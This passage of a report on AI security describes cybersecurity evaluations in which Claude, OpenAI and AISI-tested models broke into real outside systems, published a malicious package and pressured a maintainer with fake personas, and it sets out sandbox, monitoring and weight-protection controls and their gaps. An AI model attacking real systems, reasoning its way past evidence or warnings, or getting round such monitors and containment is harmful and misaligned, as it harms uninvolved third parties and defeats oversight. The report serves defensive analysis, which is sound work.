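| A person | The account that signed in and made the request, and the account that approved it | Anyone can type a false author name on a commit, as Megalodon's attackers did |
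| A job | A unique job number, its service identity, who or what started it, and the exact code and settings | Several jobs can run under the same identity |
| An agent | Its own identifier, the task and who assigned it, the commands it ran, and the files and packages it changed or installed | An agent that uses a person's credentials looks like that person |

The details about agents matter because an agent can run different commands each time it is given the same task, so investigators may not be able to find out what happened by repeating the task. SafeDep's free tool Gryph records an agent's actions in a database on the same machine. This could be enough on a laptop, but a temporary runner may disappear when the job ends, and malicious code could alter the database before then. On shared systems, the runner should send each entry to separate storage that the job can add to but not edit.

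The log also needs to connect these entries. The malicious AsyncAPI packages appeared under the name of the automated GitHub account that published the project's legitimate releases. To find the cause, an investigator would have to trace the packages to a workflow run, then to the commit that started it, and then to the stolen bot token used to make that commit.

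## Test environments for capable models

Engineers also use shared machines to find out what a new model can do, sometimes by asking it to attack something. Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model could break into a business network. An outside firm builds a small imitation network for an invented company and hides a piece of secret text, the "flag", on one of the machines. The model has to break in and retrieve it. Security professionals train with the same exercise, called capture the flag.

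A test environment built around an invented company looks like one of the safest places in AI development. A model could wreck everything inside it without anyone losing anything, because the company has no customers and the engineers can delete its machines afterwards. Anthropic ran its own tests of this kind on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data.

That reasoning counts only the assets inside the environment. A model that can break into an invented company can probably break into a real one if it finds a connection, which would harm people who knew nothing about the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to give agents internet access during these exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly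 enough as models improved.

Testers also remove some of the usual protections. Released models come with classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block requests such as writing malware. Testers learn little about what the underlying model can do from a blocked attempt, so they often switch the classifiers off. The models in Anthropic's tests kept their safety training, but the environment's containment was almost the only other safeguard between them and outside systems.

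### The four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records.

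Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet. These six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

The search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January 2026. It disclosed this on 9 September, after scanning about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. The wider scan found no other cases as severe.

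| Model | How it came to attack a real system | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | It accidentally broke its target, tried eight times to leave the task, then took a stranger's machine for part of the exercise | It gained administrator access, collected passwords, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The invented company shared its name with a real company's web address | It took passwords and keys, entered a database with several hundred rows of real data, and deleted records |
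| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, hoping its invented target would install it | Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database |
| Internal research model (one run) | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into a company's application, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script |

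In every run, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believed the prompt was accurate, and so did Irregular, the firm that built all four evaluations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

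The company, its contractor and the model therefore all had the same false belief. A false statement about its network would not have affected an ordinary program, but Claude reasoned from the statement and treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The systems' realistic appearance was weak evidence that they were real, because such exercises often include realistic details.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the run continued, and Mythos 5 was preparing another package when its session timed out. The fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

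AISI found its own incident much sooner. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert, it had stopped every run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had no barrier to get past. It caught them through general security monitoring rather than anything built for the test.

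### Operational failure and misbehaviour

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It had told the models that they were offline and that their task was to capture the flag, so they had some reason to think everything they could reach was part of the game.

By September, Anthropic had revised its assessment to include two faults in the models, though it still held that the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment. One fault was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

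The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said that the system was real at only 1 per cent of its actions. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that it was probably looking at a simulation.

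Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real network made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the target might be real, but did not significantly change its actions. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

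The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that hinted that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company's name, and Anthropic at first cited this as an encouraging sign. But the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

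AISI's incident is more troubling. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports AISI's finding that the model continued even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. This attack was different from the one on PyPI, so the finding does not contradict Anthropic's result, but it means that testers cannot rely on a warning to stop a model. In replays from one point in that run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The open connection made the attack possible, but the choice of model also mattered.

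Newer models seem to do better, though not well enough to relax containment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

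Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models misbehaved. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, has a different subject. It was based only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

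METR (2026) also checked its own tests and reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### How rare these events are

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which sounds reassuringly rare. But developers run these tests in very large numbers. If every run had the same small chance *p* of causing a break-in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in *n* runs would be:

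1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 6/141,006, a company that ran *n* = 10,000 similar tests would have about a 35 per cent chance of breaking into somebody's systems.

However, the six runs were not independent, because four were repeats of the same exercise. The invented company in that exercise happened to share a name with a real one, so every repeat carried the same risk. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000, and the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs falls to about 19 per cent. Clustering makes a batch less likely to contain an incident, but each incident affects more runs on average.

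All of the incidents also stemmed from the same kind of mistake in one contractor's evaluations, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Similarly, an independent testing company's misconfiguration let one of Meta's models reach the internet and hack a third party, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

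An average over all runs therefore obscures the difference between runs with an open connection and runs without one, which matters far more than the number of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. The rate among those would be 6 in 1,000. At that rate, another 10,000 runs with the same mistake would produce about 60 break-ins, while 10,000 runs in properly sealed environments would produce none by this route.

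The fourth incident came from runs outside the original 141,006, so adding it does not improve the estimate. Most of the 481 million transcripts in the later scan had nothing to do with hacking exercises, so dividing seven runs by that total, which gives about 1 in 69 million, does not improve it either.

With the connection open, AISI's agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, it was 9 of 43, or about 1 in 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

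### Anthropic's rules for test environments

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide security effort earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

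Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of rules, which it says it also follows. The rules do not apply to customers who use its models with the safeguards on.

Tests should run in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox, much as a credential broker keeps credentials away from a coding agent.

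Testers should verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should closely supervise these tests, which should run without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.

A simple connection check might have exposed the original mistake if it had covered enough machines. The internal research model reached the internet through its target machines, so checking only the machine where the agent started could have missed that route. Testers need to check every machine the agent is supposed to attack.

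Prompts must also state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas a false claim, like the one here, may lead the model to the wrong conclusions.

When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped 40 per cent of the time. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given only at the start might have little effect by the end. However, the replays began when the model was already well into its attack, and Anthropic thinks clear limits from the outset would probably have kept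 it from starting.

Evaluators should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. This check would not have prevented two of the four incidents, in which the target worked at first and failed during the run. A way to give up might have helped more. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Anthropic's published rules do not require such a command, although it would be easy to add and the early Opus 4.6 had tried to leave eight times.

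Finally, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model acts outside the test's scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. For its internal tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they happen.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate type that reviews a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to give network traffic at least as much weight as the model's explanations, since a connection to a public address is a violation in a sealed test regardless of what the model has written about it.

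The rules don't specify how thoroughly Anthropic will check that its partners follow them, although it has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. Anthropic's internal tests need checking too. When it searched recent ones, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face incident. Those evaluations also lacked the protections it uses for its public products.

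OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) now requires stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI has designed its new network controls so that compromising one program or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It is also removing shared services that may be vulnerable, reducing standing privileges and using its own models to test the boundaries with simulated attacks.

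For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model that was then unreleased, it covers every use with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems.

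OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in that hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would bring it closer to Anthropic's approach of blocking the action first.

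OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This test is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight. The company is also giving staff clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, since one team had seen early warning signs in late May. These rules matter because an alert does little good if the people who receive it don't recognise its importance or lack the authority to act.

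OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and says that securing its research environments has been very costly and caused delays. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

It is unclear how much of this was a response to the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, which would have required stronger protections even without the incident.

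### Realism and risk

Sealing a test off from the internet makes it less realistic. A human attacker can look up documentation, download tools and rent a server, so AISI allowed internet access in its tests. A model that cannot do these things may fail at a task it could complete in the real world. The developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs, which could harm far more people than a test run that escapes its environment.

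Testers can recover some of the realism inside the sandbox by installing common tools and documentation before the run and building imitation websites for the model to explore. They can't anticipate everything a resourceful agent might use, so they should treat the result of a sealed test as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

Keeping more safeguards on during tests is less promising. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is useful evidence about the public product, but such a test may provide little evidence of what the model could do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

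Some questions can be answered only by testing on the real internet. Anthropic allows for this, but wants to work out with the evaluator beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and requires evaluators to justify using it.

This seems the right default because the developer and the evaluator benefit from the extra realism, while strangers bear most of the risk without having agreed to it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its own incident, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on human vigilance, including that of an open-source maintainer who did not know a test was under way.

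## Internal use and the protection of model weights

Employees usually get a new model before anyone else. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that these in-house models tend to be a company's most capable. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

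Suppose the company with the support model grows to 1,000 employees and trains a large model. Everyone uses it, mostly through coding agents, and the weights are stored on the company's clusters. If the company treats all these people and agents as trusted developers, its assumptions no longer hold. A thief could reach the model through any one of the 1,000 accounts, the agents run commands that no employee chose, and most employees need only the model's answers, not its weights.

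The company also could not undo a theft, because the thief could keep running the model without any of its safeguards. The thief would pay only to run the model, not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model.

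### Four adversaries

A careless insider has legitimate access and means no harm. One example is the OpenAI employee who gave Codex standing permission to launch an unprotected copy of itself. In a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a leader of a task force on AI security said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Training helps, but RAND recommends enforcing rules in software wherever possible, citing the millions of emails meant for the US military (.mil) that were sent to addresses in Mali (.ml).

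A malicious insider intends harm and knows where the valuable files are. The motive may be a grievance, ideology or money. A foreign intelligence service may also bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Companies should therefore make such concerns easy to report, but they can't count on anyone noticing.

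An outsider with a stolen account looks like an employee in the logs. Physical security keys help because the thief may have the password but not the key. RAND advises asking for the key at every sensitive action, or whenever more than about a minute has passed since the last check.

The fourth adversary is an AI agent, which may act wrongly on its own or follow someone else's instructions. Models acted wrongly on their own when they broke into real systems during tests. In Anthropic's security exercise, Claude followed instructions in a pasted prompt and sent out an employee's cloud credentials. Vetting and the threat of prosecution, which may deter a person, have no effect on an agent.

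### Why agents are a different kind of insider

Attackers usually have either good access or large numbers. An employee can reach sensitive systems but is only one person, while a criminal group can try thousands of targets but has to break into each one. A company's own AI agents can have both advantages, because they work inside the network with real credentials and the company may run thousands of copies at once. If one copy misreads an instruction or follows a malicious one, the others may well do the same.

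Anthropic said it strengthened its security in 2026 partly because its use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that its existing access controls and monitoring "weren't built for". Delaney and colleagues add that agents doing AI research need wide access to code, training systems and computing power, and that their speed could overwhelm the people overseeing them.

Companies can oversee their agents in ways that few employees would accept. They can record everything an agent does, take away its tools, and test it thousands of times with fake opportunities to misbehave. It makes sense to give an agent narrower access than the person who assigned its task, even if that person is entirely trustworthy.

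Delaney and colleagues recommend assessing people and agents separately, asking of each whether they are able to cause harm, whether they are inclined to, and whether they would get the chance. They expect arguments that a model lacks the ability to weaken soonest, because models keep improving. Arguments that a model lacks the chance to cause harm are strongest when the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them.

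### RAND's five security levels

RAND's framework helps a company decide how much protection its weights need. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
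| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Access limited to relevant employees, with a log of who used it |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, and external security tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, and approval by more than one person |
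| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and chips that protect weights while in use |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection to the outside, and strict limits on suppliers |

Level 3 is the first level that requires protection against insiders. A company at level 2 may have good passwords, encryption and guards but little protection against an employee with legitimate access. A researcher who keeps weights on a laptop puts the company below level 2, whatever its other defences.

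From level 3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It suggests two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, because powerful attackers are likely to know about flaws unknown to the defenders.

The levels describe attackers and defences, so a company still has to decide which level a particular model requires. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the measures at level 3 were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

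### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. The most detailed plan for getting there is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March by members of a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. The task force wants companies to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips.

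One proposed design is meant to protect weights from an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It consists of a network with no outside connections and, inside it, a smaller "weight enclave" for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Anyone entering the secure areas needs the highest level of vetting or an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

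AI agents may run research experiments elsewhere on the network, on confined machines with few privileges, even if nobody has fully reviewed the code. Build systems similarly separate outsiders' code from release jobs, but here the untrusted code comes from the company's own model.

Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect many of the same defences to work, but the draft has no measures specifically for it. They also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data. Detection matters particularly for agents because of prompt injection.

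### Who may touch the weights

RAND's suggestions for level 3 show how least privilege could work at the company with 1,000 employees. All 1,000 could query the model. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work directly on the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies.

Copying the weights also requires multi-party authorisation. If an engineer wants to set up the model in a new data centre, several people must approve that copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the system records them. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights need at least two approvals, for the same reason that changes to workflow files do.

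Requiring a second approval for each request protects against all four adversaries to some degree. A colleague may catch a careless request, a malicious employee needs an accomplice, and a thief needs a second account. An agent needs a person's agreement, unless the company lets another agent approve the request. Two copies of the same model may share a fault or follow the same malicious instruction, so their agreement is weak evidence that the request is safe.

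The rule fails if people can get around it, for example by using an emergency override or opening the files through another program. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with cryptography, by dividing a secret between two people so that neither can act alone. An attacker might also take over two employees' devices and approve a change overnight. At level 4, RAND therefore recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights take effect, so that other people have time to notice and block them.

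### How a data limit slows theft

Weights are hard to steal in one respect, which is their size. A thief has to move a very large file out of the building or over the network, and egress control can make the network route extremely slow. If the file has size *S* and data can leave at a maximum rate *r*, the theft takes at least:

*t* = *S* / *r*

Suppose the model has 500 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, which makes a file of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 gigabytes per second, could transfer the file out in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

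The thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can still perform well with only 4 bits per weight. Many models are also divided into parts called experts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Taking 4 of every 16 bits from a quarter of the weights would shrink the file to one-sixteenth of its size, or 62.5 gigabytes. The table applies several limits, based on RAND's examples, to both files.

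| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1,000 GB) | Reduced file (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (ordinary connection) | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | 20 months | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 5 per cent of the full file per year | 20 years | 15 months |
| 1 per cent of the full file per year | 100 years | 6 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 18 years |

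A limit gives the company time to notice a theft. To steal the reduced file through the researchers' quotas, a thief would have to control all 50 accounts and use up every quota for more than five weeks, and the researchers would notice that they could not get their results. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the model would probably be out of date before the theft was finished.

A limit can also easily be too generous. With a quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher, 50 researchers could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the full file. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 per cent for this kind of access. A company should therefore cap the combined total. RAND advises basing the cap on a file at least ten times smaller than the real one, in case thieves find better ways to shrink the weights.

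At level 4, hardware has to enforce the limit, for instance through a cable that cannot carry data any faster. An intruder who controls the servers then cannot raise the limit by changing a software setting.

A limit on outgoing data works only if the model's legitimate output is much smaller than its weights. A popular public service that produced a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send out a terabyte in about three days. A limit low enough to stop theft would therefore also stop the service. Internal use produces less traffic because it involves fewer people, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing it further by processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave.

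A data limit does little to protect secrets that take up almost no space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the research ideas behind a model, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. A data limit also doesn't stop an insider from misusing the model inside the company, or an agent from sabotaging the training of the next model.

### Protecting weights inside the chip

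Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot inspect.

RAND sets three main conditions for a chip's protected area to secure model weights. The protected area must generate the encryption key and never release it. It must run only code that reviewers have checked and signed in advance. That code may decrypt the weights and run the model, but may output only the model's response. The chip can also prove its identity and configuration to another computer, which can refuse to send sensitive data if the chip is running the wrong software. An engineer with full control of the server could still switch it off, but could not read the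 weights.

Current chips don't achieve all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and some protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor. Attackers might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. New security features take years to reach finished chips, so companies have to ask manufacturers for them well in advance.

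The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step. More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring, but those interests bear more on other items in the ranking. Neither measure replaces access control, because an employee who is allowed to use the model can still misuse it.

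### Anthropic's hardening in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, putting aside other work, including research, where necessary. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its security. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was adding agents and new infrastructure quickly.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access remains available even when nobody is using it, so anyone who steals the account gets it too. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers now have to justify a connection before opening it, whereas many networks allow outbound connections until someone notices a dangerous one and closes it.

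Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. They no longer trust a program just because it is on the same network. That kind of trust left many Ray clusters open. The company also retired old configurations and shared services, isolated its workloads more tightly, and began logging more activity on individual machines.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

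This description comes from Anthropic itself, and it does not include the number of accounts that lost access or the results of any attacks on the new defences. The reassignments are good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, because they delayed products it could have sold. They also suggest that much work remained, and Anthropic had acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that defending against sophisticated insiders required more security than it had achieved.

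OpenAI and Google DeepMind recognise the same threats. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards to withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside or outside the company. Google DeepMind's framework describes possible measures for important internal uses where a model might undermine human control. These are statements of principle, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's list. OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident more closely resemble that list, since they also included fewer standing privileges and stronger isolation between internal networks.

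### What companies log and review

A company can control its internal agents by blocking actions before they happen or by examining records afterwards, which is called offline monitoring. Anthropic uses both methods. It puts its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or has a classifier check their actions, and an automated reviewer examines changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Its February report also covers offline monitoring of employees' use of Claude Code.

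*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company might oversee its coding agents. In this reconstruction, software flags suspicious activity in the logs, filters remove likely false alarms, and another program summarises what remains. People then study a minority of cases in depth. A person also normally reviews an agent's code before it enters the main codebase.

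One weakness they identify is that the monitor responds about 30 minutes after an action. An agent that takes 100 actions a minute could take 3,000 in that time. Over the ordinary connection in the earlier calculation, the full file of weights would be copied out in less than half that time. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour makes the same monitor far more useful, because only 200 kilobytes could leave before the alert.

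Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents identify someone who can expand a model's internal use, but not always someone who can restrict or pause it. They don't claim that companies lack such a person, but employees who receive an alert at night need to know who can act on it.

According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offline monitoring at Anthropic still did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists a section of Anthropic's report about unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

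Outsiders have begun to check such claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where indicated in the report.

New laws may produce more evidence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues want these reports to include how many people have each kind of access and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch. They propose that developers share details about insider threats with regulators in confidence, since a malicious employee could use them to avoid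 detection.

### Whether these controls slow research

Researchers have good reason to worry that protecting weights will hinder their work. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, which RAND's security level 3 would allow only on an isolated network. At level 5, companies might be unable to train one model across several sites, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks.

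The experts RAND consulted argued most about measures that would damage productivity. Some thought weights could never be secure unless a company restricted access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They were just as divided on data limits, which some thought would stop theft with little effect on legitimate work and others expected to fail and severely harm that work.

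Much of the disagreement depends on what researchers need to take out of the protected area. A limit of one gigabyte a month would hardly affect someone who trains a model on the cluster and retrieves a page of test results, but someone who studies the model's internal activity may produce far more data than that in an afternoon and would have to analyze it inside the protected area. RAND believes well-designed interfaces could remove much of the conflict, although companies would have to build them first.

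Companies can also reserve the strictest controls for their most dangerous models. Researchers can often test an idea on a small model whose theft would matter little, and move to a strictly protected model only if the idea seems to work. At the company with 1,000 employees, most of the inconvenience would then fall on the 100 or so people who work with the weights, and the other 900 could keep using the model much as before.

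Putting off security work can also disrupt development later. Anthropic had to stop most product development to strengthen its defences quickly, and OpenAI reported delays when it secured its research systems after the Hugging Face incident. Some of that disruption was probably avoidable, because it is easier to restrict access to a new cluster than to one that hundreds of people already rely on.

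## Limited release to selected partners

A developer that gives outside organisations early access to a model begins to rely on their security. Suppose the company with 1,000 employees offers its new model to 40 partners, including a bank. The company has vetted the bank and signed a contract with it, but the people using the model will be the bank's security engineers, some of whom work for a staffing contractor. They sign in from laptops the company has never seen, and if one of them leaves, nobody may think to tell the company.

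The company can decide that the bank is trustworthy, but people connect to the model through individual accounts. Even a careful bank can have a contractor who shares a password or an old account that nobody closed. The company also has less power to respond than it would with its own staff, since it cannot inspect a bank employee's laptop and may not know their name.

Partners normally use the model through an interface, so the developer can still cut them off.

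### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Project Glasswing had 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations.

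Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The story relied on documents and one unnamed source. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

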